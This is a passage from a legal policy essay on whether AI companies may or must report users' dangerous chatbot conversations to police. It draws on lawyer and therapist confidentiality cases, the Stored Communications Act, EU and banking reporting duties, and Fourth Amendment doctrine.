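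This is a strong argument for reporting the most urgent threats without a judge's permission, but many threats are less urgent. In the Tumbler Ridge case, months passed between OpenAI's ban and the killings, so a judge would have had time to consider the conversations. Anthropic took nearly four days to notify the police of the threat to its chief executive, and a judge might have decided sooner. Reviewers can't know in advance how long they have. Still, a company that cites urgency as its reason for not asking a judge should be able to show that the case was urgent. Of the published standards, only OpenAI's limits referrals to imminent harm.

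A judge can sometimes be involved even when a case is urgent. As the Ninth Circuit noted in *Napster*, courts accept a lower standard of proof and less argument in grand jury cases because speed and secrecy matter there. Prosecutors still cannot decide for themselves that the privilege no longer applies. A similar shortened procedure might work for referrals that can wait a day or two. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, or a little over two a day. Judges could handle that number, though they could not read everything the software flags. Legislators would probably have to create the procedure, and the judge would hear only the company's account, because telling the user could be dangerous.

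Cheon and colleagues suggest that the company send only what the police need to prevent the harm, such as relevant excerpts and identifying details, and that the police use legal process to get more. The company could then warn the police quickly without giving them a user's whole history. But excerpts can mislead, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained, so they should include the chatbot's replies.

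### Other checks on referrals

If no judge reviews a referral beforehand, other checks could partly substitute, such as companies publishing more exact thresholds for reporting. Cheon and colleagues want companies to disclose which facts decide a case, such as the target, means, timing and preparations, along with any exceptions, but not how the detection software works. Users could then predict roughly what would lead to a report. A few might use the list to avoid detection, though someone careful enough to study it could also keep his plans out of the chat. The greater weakness is that a published standard does not show whether staff follow it.

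Cheon and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by de Mello Barreto for independent oversight where the law obliges companies to monitor and report misuse. Such oversight could apply equally well to voluntary monitoring and reporting. An outside auditor could compare a sample of referrals with the company's published criteria, and also read conversations that reviewers decided not to report, which would reveal missed dangers. The audit would expose private conversations to another reader, and it would usually come too late to help the people in the sample. But it could allow the company to correct a bad standard before applying it to thousands more people.

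Individual users would benefit from being told afterwards that a company had reported them. Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies do this once the danger has passed. A company could delay or omit the notice if it would obstruct an investigation, increase the risk or breach a legal duty of secrecy, but would have to record why. Cheon and colleagues make notice a recommendation because none of the laws they used as models requires it. The US health privacy rules come closest, since patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures. Users who are arrested will probably learn of the report anyway, so notice matters most to those whom the police investigated and then left alone. These are also the users most likely to have been reported by mistake.

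The proposal from Cheon and colleagues that most resembles the crime-fraud procedure would have a judge decide separately whether the state may punish a user for the conversation itself. As in a privilege dispute, the judge would examine one conversation that someone wanted to use for a stated purpose, and the defendant could presumably respond. In the Florida case, for instance, the judge could ask whether the woman had obtained the gun she wrote about.

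This review would come after the police had read the conversation and perhaps made an arrest, so it could not have spared the Brazilian farmer his weeks in custody. Since prosecutors could still use the conversation to prove other crimes, the review would do little to discourage companies from reporting too much. The proposal also leaves open how strong the evidence must be. Judges would have to choose between something like a reasonable basis and a preponderance of the evidence, and a user whose words were ambiguous could be punished or go free depending on which they chose.

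## Losing privilege compared with being reported: lawyers and therapists

The crime-fraud exception has no effect until someone demands a lawyer's evidence. If a client asks for help with a false alibi for a planned fire, the exception doesn't govern whether the lawyer should call the police before it happens. Other rules govern that decision for lawyers and therapists, and they are a better guide to what an AI provider might do about a dangerous user.

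### What lawyers must refuse and what they may reveal

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of professional conduct, and each state adopts its own version. Rule 1.2(d), reproduced in *ABA 50 States Adoption of MRPC 1.2c*, forbids lawyers to assist conduct they know to be criminal or fraudulent. They may still discuss the legal consequences of any plan, so a lawyer can tell a client what sentence arson carries but can't help prepare a false alibi.

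Rule 1.16, set out in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, requires a lawyer to withdraw if the client persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has explained the limits on the lawyer's help. The lawyer does not have to withdraw merely because the client suggests such a use. According to the association's comment on the rule, a client may suggest it in the hope that professional obligations will not constrain the lawyer.

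Since August 2023, the rule has also required lawyers to look into the facts before they take on a client (Ratnaswamy 2024, *Factual Inquiry in Accepting and Continuing Representations*). The duty continues throughout the representation. The ABA's comment gives the example of a client who has always bought local property through simple companies with a local bank's money, but then asks for a multi-tier corporate structure in another state and wants to route the funds through the lawyer's own account. The lawyer should then ask more questions.

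This duty is the closest thing in the lawyers' rules to a provider's monitoring, and it gives some support to the claim that a provider may check for misuse of its service. But lawyers adjust their inquiries to the risk each client poses, whereas a provider's software checks everyone. If the inquiry reveals misuse, the lawyer must decline the work or withdraw under Rule 1.16, which corresponds to closing an account rather than reporting the user to the police.

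The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* allows a lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". It also allows a lawyer to reveal a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to substantially damage someone's finances or property, but only if the client has used the lawyer's services to further it.

So whether the client used the lawyer's services matters only when money or property is at stake. When someone may die, the lawyer can disclose what the client said even if the client never asked for help and no crime is involved. The comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The legal profession has therefore dropped the crime-fraud test in the cases that providers most want to report. A man who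 tells his lawyer that he will shoot his manager tomorrow generally keeps his privilege, but the lawyer may still call the police.

For hacking and fraud, the lawyers' rule, Rule 1.6, permits reporting in fewer cases than some providers' policies do. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for software to steal a retailer's customer records, and the chatbot refuses. A provider that followed Rule 1.6 would have no grounds to report him, because he has not used the service to further the theft. If the chatbot had written the software, the provider might have grounds. Anthropic's policy on preventing serious harm to property doesn't draw this distinction.

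The ABA's rule once required the death or injury to be imminent. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers Competing Obligations* gives the example of a company whose discarded plutonium may take years to poison anyone. Under the old wording, its lawyer had to keep quiet. The current wording requires the harm to be reasonably certain, however far off it is. That might suit OpenAI better than the word "imminent", which it has kept while no longer requiring a user to mention a time. But few threats of violence are reasonably certain months in advance, because a shooting, unlike the spread of plutonium into groundwater, depends on a choice that the user may not have made yet.

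Disclosure under the ABA's rule is optional. Flatt (2020), in *Disclosing the Danger*, notes that every state either requires or allows lawyers to disclose client activities that result in death or substantial bodily harm. North Dakota and Illinois require it, and the Illinois rule is that a lawyer "shall reveal" the information. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* concerns a lawyer who asked whether the rule obliged him to tell a court about his client's heroin addiction, to save the client's life. Some lawyers therefore do have a duty to report, but it applies to what they learn while representing someone, and they don't have to search for dangerous clients.

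States keep these exceptions narrow partly to protect public safety. The comment in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.6* argues that a client who expects disclosure will hide the facts that would let the lawyer talk him out of a harmful plan. North Dakota's comment adds that the lawyer should first try to persuade the client, when practical, and then reveal no more than necessary.

### The lawyer who warned and would not testify

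On June 21, 1994, Joseph Tyree consulted Jeffrey Purcell, a legal aid lawyer in Boston, about an order to leave his apartment. Tyree had recently lost his job as a maintenance man in the same building, and while they talked he threatened to burn the building down. Purcell deliberated at length and then told a police lieutenant about the threat. When officers arrived with the eviction party the next day, they found containers of gasoline, bottles with wicks attached, disconnected smoke detectors and gasoline poured on a hallway floor. Police arrested Tyree, and prosecutors charged him with attempted arson.

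Prosecutors wanted Purcell to testify about the conversation. One judge refused to make him, and the trial ended in a hung jury. Before the second trial, another judge ordered him to testify, and Purcell asked the state's highest court to intervene.

In *Purcell v. District Attorney for Suffolk District* (1997), nobody disputed that Purcell, a lawyer, had been free to warn the police about his client, Tyree. Massachusetts rules at the time let a lawyer reveal a client's intention to commit any crime, along with the information needed to prevent it. But the state's Supreme Judicial Court held that this permission "tells us nothing about the admissibility" of what Purcell had revealed. For him to testify under the crime-fraud exception, prosecutors had to show that Tyree had more likely than not sought Purcell's advice or assistance to further a crime. They had shown only that Tyree talked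 about a fire and then prepared to set one.

The court kept the lawyer's warning separate from the lawyer's testimony partly so that lawyers would go on reporting such conversations. It reasoned that lawyers would hesitate to warn anyone if prosecutors could then make them testify against their own clients. Some would start by cautioning clients that certain things might not stay secret, and clients would say less. Lawyers would then hear about fewer threats and have fewer chances to dissuade a client or alert the police.

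The court also applied this reasoning to the private review that judges can conduct before ruling on the exception. It accepted that Tyree's preparations gave real grounds for suspicion, which might justify such a review. But it told judges to consider first whether even a private review would serve the public interest when the conversation was known only because a lawyer had acted against his client's interests to protect others.

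Prosecutors also argued that the threat was never privileged, because Tyree did not need to make it to get advice about his eviction. The court disagreed, holding that if a client states an intention to commit a crime while seeking legal advice, the statement stays privileged unless he wanted help with the crime. It set aside the order to testify and sent the case back for a judge to examine whether Tyree had wanted such help.

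The same court, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, went further in *In re Grand Jury Investigation* (2009). Two days after losing a ruling in a child protection case, a father left six messages on his lawyer's answering machine between 1:08 and 1:24 a.m. He said he knew where the judge lived, mentioned that she had two children, and said some people needed to be "exterminated with prejudice". The lawyer withdrew and told the judge. Prosecutors conceded that the crime-fraud exception did not apply, but argued that late-night threats were not requests for legal help.

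The court still protected the messages. It wanted to let clients vent about the legal system, because venting can lead to a discussion of their lawful options. It also thought that clients would be unable to predict what was privileged if relevance were tested case by case.

The Florida woman who wrote to Claude about the sheriff's office had no such protection, and prosecutors charged her over the reported messages themselves. If a rule like *Purcell*'s had applied, Anthropic could still have warned the police, and officers could have visited her and looked into whether she had a gun, but prosecutors would have needed other evidence to convict her. Cheon and colleagues' proposal that a judge approve any punishment for the conversation itself would give users some of this protection.

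It is uncertain how far *Purcell*'s reasons apply to providers. A lawyer owes the client loyalty and may hesitate to expose him to prison, while an AI company has no similar tie to a user it has just banned. The company would probably report the user whether or not prosecutors could use the conversation. The concern about candor applies better, because users who expect their words to help convict them may stop typing them, and the provider would then lose the warning signs it relies on. The rule can also make guilt harder to prove. Tyree's first jury could not agree on a verdict without Purcell's testimony, despite the gasoline on the floor.

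### A public safety exception in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man accused of a violent sexual assault on a sex worker saw a psychiatrist whom his lawyer had hired to help with the defense, and told him about a detailed plan to kidnap and kill other sex workers in Vancouver. Lawyer-client privilege covered what the man said because the psychiatrist was working for the defense. When the psychiatrist later learned that his concerns would not come up at sentencing, he went to court for permission to disclose them.

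A majority of the court recognized an exception to that privilege for public safety. A judge should consider whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the danger is death or serious injury, and whether it is imminent. Disclosure should include only what is needed to protect against the danger. Three dissenting judges would have let the psychiatrist give his opinion that the man was dangerous while keeping the man's own incriminating words secret.

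The crime-fraud exception would have been a poor fit because the accused had not asked the psychiatrist for help with a killing. The Canadian exception depends on danger, as OpenAI's standard for referral does, and it closely resembles Cheon and colleagues' criteria of seriousness, imminence and an identifiable target. It is therefore a much better legal model for referrals than the crime-fraud exception. But the psychiatrist had examined the man in person, and he asked a court before disclosing anything.

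### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

Therapists came under a duty to act on such dangers through the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court was deciding only whether a lawsuit could go ahead, so it took its facts from the complaint. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his psychologist that he would kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit Poddar. Officers detained him, found him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered that no one take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October 1969.

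Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's behavior or to warn those it endangers, unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Poddar's therapists had told the police, but the court still allowed the parents to claim that this was not enough. According to Lior, California's statute now lets therapists meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

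The therapists' professional bodies objected that psychiatrists predict violence badly and tend to overpredict it. The court answered that therapists need only show ordinary professional skill, and that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. The court had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could confine certain offenders as dangerous, but it distinguished that case because a warning to a victim does not confine anyone. An AI provider can't rely on this distinction so easily, because its reports go to the police and can lead to custody, as the Brazilian farmer's case shows.

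The majority in *Tarasoff* also used a version of the inference from lost privilege to reporting. California's evidence code removes the psychotherapist privilege if the therapist reasonably believes that a patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. The majority took this exception as evidence of how the legislature had balanced secrecy against safety, and concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

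Justice Clark, dissenting, called the inference erroneous because a judge supervises a therapist's disclosures in court, and the administration of justice gives a reason for them that is absent elsewhere. His objection applies at least as strongly to using the crime-fraud exception to defend a provider's call to the police. The majority had a better starting point than that defense does, because the California exception is about preventing danger. The majority still needed the special relationship to establish a duty.

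### Whether the therapist can testify

Federal courts have disagreed about whether a dangerous patient also loses his privilege at a criminal trial. In *Jaffee v. Redmond*, the case that created the federal psychotherapist privilege, the Supreme Court wrote in a footnote that the privilege must give way if a serious threat "can be averted only by means of a disclosure by the therapist". The Court did not say whether disclosure meant a warning, testimony or both.

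In *United States v. Glass* (1998), a psychiatric patient told his therapist that he wanted to shoot President Clinton. The Tenth Circuit read the footnote as allowing the therapist's evidence only if the threat was serious when the patient made it and disclosure was the only way to avert the harm. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider both points.

The Sixth Circuit refused to recognize a dangerous-patient exception in *United States v. Hayes* (2000), which concerned a postal worker who had told therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor. The Ninth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Chase* (2003), although it upheld the patient's conviction because admitting the psychiatrist's testimony was harmless error. Both courts treated the therapist's duty to protect as separate from testimony at trial. By the time of trial, the warning has usually served its purpose, and testimony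 mainly helps to punish the patient.

*Hayes* and *Chase* therefore treat therapists almost as *Purcell* treats lawyers. Their reading also fits the footnote better, since testimony at a trial months later is rarely the only way to avert a threat. *Glass* is more permissive about testimony, but its condition would be hard to meet for the same reason.

The First Circuit extended the crime-fraud exception to therapy in a 1999 grand jury case. Prosecutors suspected a man of describing invented disabilities to his therapists so that they would unknowingly support false insurance claims. The court reasoned that a patient who uses a therapist to commit fraud deserves no more protection than a client who uses a lawyer that way. This is good evidence that judges would attach the exception to a chatbot privilege if they created one. But the exception would apply to a man who tricks a chatbot into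 drafting false medical histories, not to a patient who describes a wish to kill his supervisor.

### Did the duty to warn save lives?

Clark predicted that the duty to warn would produce "a net increase in violence". Patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment or hold back, and some would become violent for lack of help. Therapists who feared lawsuits would report or confine people to protect themselves. He cited an estimate that hospitals held as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act.

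The economist Griffin Edwards tested the prediction in a 2014 article, *Doing Their Duty*. States adopted duties to warn at different times and in different forms, so he could compare changes in their homicide rates while controlling for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5 percent.

The result is some evidence against the assumption that more reporting means fewer deaths, but it is far from conclusive. Edwards used statewide data, so he could not tell whether the killers had left or avoided therapy because of the law. People who are in therapy, or would be without the law, probably commit a small share of all homicides, so a 5 percent increase in the total would mean the laws had a very large effect on this group. Violent crime also rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and early 1990s, more in some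 states than in others, and these swings may have coincided with new laws.

Even if Edwards is right about therapists, his result might not apply to chatbots, because the harm he describes comes from losing treatment that works. Frightening violent people away from a chatbot could also lead to deaths if talking to it calms some of them or leads them to a doctor. But if it does nothing for them, or feeds their obsession, a provider loses little by scaring them off except the chance to detect them.

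### A duty to protect for AI companies

Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes a narrow duty for AI companies that would arise only after software had flagged a user's behavior and people had reviewed it. The duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats. Because a company would have no duty if it knew nothing, the proposal doesn't require monitoring, but it also gives companies a reason to stop reviewing, as Lior acknowledges. She expects courts to reject willful blindness as an excuse. Courts might find that hard when a company has made conversations unreadable to itself to protect privacy, as Meta has in one WhatsApp mode.

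Her proposal still has to establish the special relationship that *Tarasoff* required. The campus police in that case knew about Poddar's threat, spoke to him and had him in custody, but the court held that they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff and so no duty to warn her. A provider's reviewers, who read a stranger's messages and decide whether to act, look more like those officers than like Poddar's psychologist. Lior could answer that a provider deals with its user continuously, often about intimate matters. That answer is weak for someone who mostly asks for help with spreadsheets. It is strongest for people who talk to a chatbot in place of a therapist, and Tech Policy Lab quotes Ryan Calo as wondering whether a therapist's obligation to warn would be appropriate for them.

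It is also hard to say what standard of care would apply to content reviewers. *Tarasoff* holds therapists to the standard of other competent therapists, but content reviewers don't belong to a comparable profession, and OpenAI hasn't published its detailed criteria. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result in *Tarasoff* but not with all of its reasoning, asked "what standards?" even about psychiatrists. He would have imposed a duty only on therapists who had actually predicted violence.

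The choice between Mosk's rule and the majority's could matter in a case like Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and did not identify credible and imminent planning, so the company would have a strong defense under Mosk's rule. Under the majority's rule, the families could argue that competent reviewers would have recognized the danger. British Columbia's courts don't have to follow either rule, and the province's lawsuit against OpenAI will depend on Canadian law.

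The claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raise a different issue. The man accused of killing two people there allegedly discussed with ChatGPT at length how to use his weapon most effectively. If ChatGPT gave him useful answers, the victims' families could argue that OpenAI contributed to the harm, without having to show that it had a therapist's duty to warn. A ruling against OpenAI on that ground would be a reason to make ChatGPT refuse more reliably, but it would not by itself establish that OpenAI must report users whom ChatGPT has refused to help.

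Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father blames Google's chatbot Gemini for his son's suicide. The complaint alleges that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it. Lior considers this a compelling case for a duty to protect. Under her narrow version of that duty, though, the flags would not be enough to trigger it unless a person had reviewed them. Restricting the account or contacting a family member might have been more useful than calling the police.

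In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, the law professor Eugene Volokh is skeptical of *Tarasoff* but points out that ordinary negligence law could create a similar duty without it. People must already take reasonable care when they do something that might help someone else cause harm, such as lending a car. A carmaker contributes to a drunk driver's crash by supplying the car, so a court might ask why the car did not report his swerving to the police. A court could ask the same about a smart speaker that answers suspicious questions. Volokh thinks that legislatures or courts may have to protect privacy deliberately, because existing legal principles would otherwise push manufacturers toward surveillance.

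His worry is a good reason to tie any duty to what a company already knows, as Lior does, rather than to what it could have learned by watching more closely. But companies can change how much they know. If courts hold OpenAI liable because its staff read a conversation, it can be sued in more cases each time its detection software improves. It will then have reason either to report most of the conversations its staff read or to have them read fewer.

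### When refusing is not enough

A provider can make its chatbot refuse to help, and it can close the user's account. In most states, the legal profession requires lawyers only to take the equivalent steps of refusing to help and ending the representation. Refusal does the most good when the user needs the help. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent may be stuck without expert instructions, although he can try another chatbot. Refusal does little to stop a man who already has a rifle and says he will use it, because he hasn't asked for any help that the provider could withhold.

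Lawyers and therapists have grounds for reporting that providers mostly lack. Purcell had met Tyree, knew about the eviction and could judge how he spoke. A therapist has training and a history with the patient, and can change the treatment before calling anyone. A provider's reviewers have only text and usually can't question its author. But a therapist who reports a patient may destroy a treatment that was keeping him from violence. A provider that has already decided to ban a user doesn't face that risk, because the ban itself ends whatever good the chatbot was doing him.

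Like a lawyer or therapist, an AI provider may know of a danger and have the means to warn someone. Anyone in that position has a reason to act, with or without a professional license. A neighbor who overheard a credible plan to burn down an occupied building would be right to call the police. But the common law doesn't usually make the neighbor liable for keeping quiet, which is why the duty in *Tarasoff* depended on a special relationship. The example therefore supports permission to report grave and credible threats more strongly than it supports a duty to report them.

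Closing an account can also make the danger harder to see. A lawyer who withdraws may never hear from the client again, and a banned user can move to another company's chatbot or, as in Tumbler Ridge, open a second account. Staff who ban someone for planning violence should therefore decide at the same time whether to warn anyone.

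## Laws that permit or require companies to report

An AI company in the United States that wants to warn the police about a user may need legal authority to hand over the user's conversation. That authority comes mainly from a 1986 statute on stored communications, not from privilege law. Other statutes require companies to report certain customers. These laws fit AI providers more closely than the crime-fraud exception does, because legislators wrote them for businesses that hold other people's records and may learn of a crime or a danger from them.

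### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act bars companies that offer the public email, messaging or online storage from knowingly disclosing the contents of customers' communications. It also restricts them from giving the government other information about a customer, such as a name. It does not stop a company from reading what it stores on its own servers. Related rules do limit monitoring, but de Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that they make exceptions for consent and the ordinary course of business. He adds that the legal value of consent through a privacy policy is often in doubt.

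Section 2702(b)(8) is the most important exception for referrals. It allows a company to disclose a communication to a government agency if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It therefore covers a man who writes that he will shoot his manager tomorrow, even though the crime-fraud exception generally does not. It does not cover a shop owner's false invoices, which fall under the crime-fraud exception.

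The permission is broader than many descriptions of it. When Congress wrote the exception in 2001, a company had to reasonably believe that the danger was immediate. In 2002 Congress replaced reasonable belief with good faith and removed the word "immediate", but De Mello Barreto still describes the rule in the older, stricter terms. Under the current wording, OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" danger is probably stricter than the law requires. OpenAI could have reported the Tumbler Ridge account under this exception in June 2025 if its staff had believed in good faith that there was an emergency.

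In this exception, "government agencies" means U.S. federal, state and local agencies, so it does not clearly cover giving a conversation to the police in Canada or Brazil. That may be why OpenAI told the FBI about the Brazilian farmer and left the FBI to tell Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

As a modest check, Congress later required the attorney general to report each year to two congressional committees. The report must state how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about, and summarize the grounds for disclosure in cases that the department closed without charges. Those cases are the most likely to include users whom a company reported by mistake. The requirement doesn't cover disclosures to local police and sheriffs.

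The act's other exceptions matter when nobody's life is at risk, such as when a user asks a chatbot for software to steal a retailer's customer records. The provider could argue that the user consented to disclosure by accepting its terms. It could also claim that it was protecting its own rights or property, which would be convincing if the user had attacked the provider's systems but not if he was targeting the retailer's. A third exception lets a company give the police communications that appear to concern a crime, but only if it obtained them inadvertently, which would be hard to show if it found them by running software to look for crimes.

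The act may not cover chatbots at all. Congress designed it for services that carry messages between people or store files for them, whereas a chatbot user writes to the company's own software. If the company is the intended recipient, it can itself consent to disclosure, much as anyone who receives a letter may show it to the police, and the act would give the user almost no protection. The act's rules for storage and processing services fit chatbots better, but they apply only if the company has no authority to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. A company that trains its models on conversations might fail this condition, though it might meet it for users who have opted out of training. As in *Heppner*, users' protection would depend partly on the provider's terms.

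One argument that the Stored Communications Act covers AI providers is that OpenAI already reports child sexual abuse material under a law that applies to the same kinds of service. It would be awkward for the company to report users as such a service and then deny being one if they sued over a disclosure.

Whether the act applies matters little in a true emergency. If it applies, its emergency exception permits the report, and if it doesn't, the provider needs no exception. So under American law, providers may already report the most urgent threats without relying on the crime-fraud exception. Whether the act applies matters more for hacking, fraud and plans with no date, where the provider's terms might be its only ground for disclosure.

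### Duties to report what a company already knows

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Companies must report once they actually know of the material, but the law explicitly does not require them to monitor users or search for it. The largest services face fines of up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly and willfully fail to report.

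Section 2258A is the clearest American example of a duty to report without a duty to monitor, but it is a weaker model for threats of violence than for child abuse material. An image of child abuse is illegal whatever its owner plans to do, so a company can recognize the offense from the file. A conversation about an attack is often lawful, and the company has to predict what the user will do. Congress treated predictions differently even within section 2258A. A company *must* report an apparent offense, but it *may* report facts that only suggest someone is planning to produce or share such material.

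Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to report some suspected crimes before they happen. If a service becomes aware of information suggesting that someone has committed, is committing or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned. Suspicion is enough, and the threat does not have to be imminent. A user who has bought a gun for an attack but has not chosen a date would probably fall under Article 18, though OpenAI might not report him under its stated standard.

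The Digital Services Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor users, and its preamble says it gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes. Article 18 is therefore the closest existing law to the narrow duty that Lior proposes for AI companies. It is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service. A saved chat history looks like information stored at the user's request, but a temporary conversation that the company soon deletes fits that definition less well.

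Like Lior, de Mello Barreto acknowledges that a duty to report based on what a company already knows may encourage it to stop looking. For example, Meta reports abuse images that it finds on public Facebook pages, but encryption keeps it from detecting them on WhatsApp. An AI company could similarly avoid seeing users' conversations by running its models on their own devices.

### The banking model

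Congress went further with banks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them keep records of customers and transactions and report large cash payments. Since the 1990s they have also had to file suspicious-activity reports with a bureau of the US Treasury. Under rules adopted in 1996, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the law. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can't avoid this duty by not checking transactions, and regulators expect it to run a monitoring program. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and Congress has protected it from lawsuits over it.

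This duty both to monitor and to report is the full version of the third claim about AI providers. If Congress applied it to chatbots, a user might never learn that a company had reported him, and could not sue the company for carelessness.

De Mello Barreto would borrow from both the child-protection and banking laws, but only for catastrophic misuse such as designing a pathogen or attacking critical infrastructure. His main reason is that a company acting alone can only ban a dangerous user, who can then go to a competitor, while a central reporting system could alert other developers. He cites a recent attempt, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to tell the state attorney general about AI safety incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, but the governor vetoed it.

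He also suggests making AI companies keep certain records, as banks do, and relies on *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. He reads the decision as depending on the act's focus on specific kinds of transaction, a clear link to law enforcement needs, and the government's need for legal process to see the records. Because chatbot conversations reveal more than bank statements, he proposes further safeguards:

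- Software would look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse.
- Companies could not send conversations in bulk if nothing had flagged them, and would delete records after a set period.
- The police could not use the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm.
- Independent boards would review the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access.

*Shultz* supports the recordkeeping half of this plan better than the reporting half. Suspicious-activity reports go to the government without any legal process, and Congress did not authorize them until 1992. The Court did consider the domestic cash reports, but it did not decide whether they violated customers' rights, because the customers who sued had not shown that any of their own transactions had to be reported.

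De Mello Barreto's safeguards are also much stricter than providers' current practices. The Florida woman's message about the sheriff's office would fall outside his system because it concerned neither a pathogen nor a cyberattack. His argument is good support for a duty to report someone who tries to make a biological weapon, but it does not defend the referrals that providers are known to have made.

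### When the state makes lawyers report

Governments have also applied money-laundering rules to lawyers. These attempts are the closest legal test of whether the state can force someone to report the people who confide in him.

French law required lawyers to report suspicions of money laundering. Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, argued that this violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence. In *Michaud v. France* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the duty to report interfered with this right but upheld the duty for two main reasons. First, it applied when lawyers took part in transactions such as property sales or managed money for clients, not when they defended clients in court. Second, lawyers reported to the head of their bar association, who passed the report to the authorities only after checking that the law called for it.

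The French rules also exempted legal advice, unless the client wanted it for money laundering. This limit closely resembles the crime-fraud exception, and here a client's bad purpose can lead to a report. It is probably the best legal example of the link between bad purpose and reporting that defenders of reporting by AI providers want to draw. But the legislature had to create the duty to report separately, and it required each report to go to an independent lawyer first.

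In 2001, Canada also ordered its lawyers to report suspicious transactions, but it withdrew the requirement after courts suspended it. The country's Supreme Court considered milder rules in *Canada v. Federation of Law Societies* (2015). Lawyers had to verify their clients' identities and keep records of the money they handled, and officials could search law offices for those records without a warrant. The court struck down even these rules as they applied to lawyers. It held that the searches did not adequately protect privileged material. A majority added that the state may not give lawyers duties that undermine their commitment to their clients' causes.

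The majority's principle would not help chatbot users much, because a provider has no professional commitment to a user's cause. The French arrangement is more useful. An independent body could receive reports from AI companies and forward only those that met a legal standard. It would have less reason than a provider to forward doubtful cases, because nobody would sue it for hosting the conversation. Reports of money laundering can usually wait a few days for such a check, but a provider would still need to be able to call the police directly in the most urgent cases, such as a threat to shoot someone tomorrow.

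### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not apply to a company that searches its own records for its own reasons, so prosecutors can generally use what the company finds and reports. But if the government requires a company to search, the company may become the government's agent. A court could then exclude the evidence, and some of the dangerous users the law was meant to catch might avoid conviction as a result.

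In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man convicted of child exploitation offenses argued that section 2258A had made Yahoo and Facebook government agents when they searched his accounts. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto). The companies were free not to search, and they had their own reasons for keeping abuse off their services.

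A reporting duty modeled on section 2258A should therefore survive a challenge of this kind. But a law that made AI companies screen every conversation for threats would remove their freedom to choose whether to search, which was important in *Rosenow*.

A company's searches can also count as government searches when the law strongly encourages them without requiring them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed but did not require railroads to test workers for drugs after certain incidents. The Court treated the tests as government searches because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. It upheld them as reasonable because of the danger on the railroads. A court might hesitate to extend this reasoning from employees in a heavily regulated industry to everyone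 who uses a chatbot, even though screening for planned attacks also has a safety purpose.

Human review by a provider can affect whether police need a warrant to read what it reports. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images and reported them, although no employee had opened the files. The Ninth Circuit held that an officer needed a warrant to open them, because doing so showed him more than Google had seen. Two other federal appeals courts have ruled the other way in similar cases. If courts applied *Wilson* to chatbots, police could read a reported conversation without a warrant if the provider's staff had already read it, but a defendant would have grounds to object if the provider had forwarded it unread after an automated flag.

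The Fourth Amendment applies more directly when the police demand records from a company. Under Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, people generally had no constitutional protection for information they gave voluntarily to a third party such as a bank. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the government nonetheless needs a warrant to get the contents of email from a provider. The court did not think that a provider's ability to read messages ended its customers' privacy. But it suggested that a provider might end that privacy by announcing that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" the messages, which is quite similar to what AI companies now tell users.

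In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a cell phone's location. De Mello Barreto takes three questions from the decision: how revealing the information is, how much of it there is, and whether people can avoid producing it. He thinks the third gives chatbot users their weakest argument, because they choose what to type.

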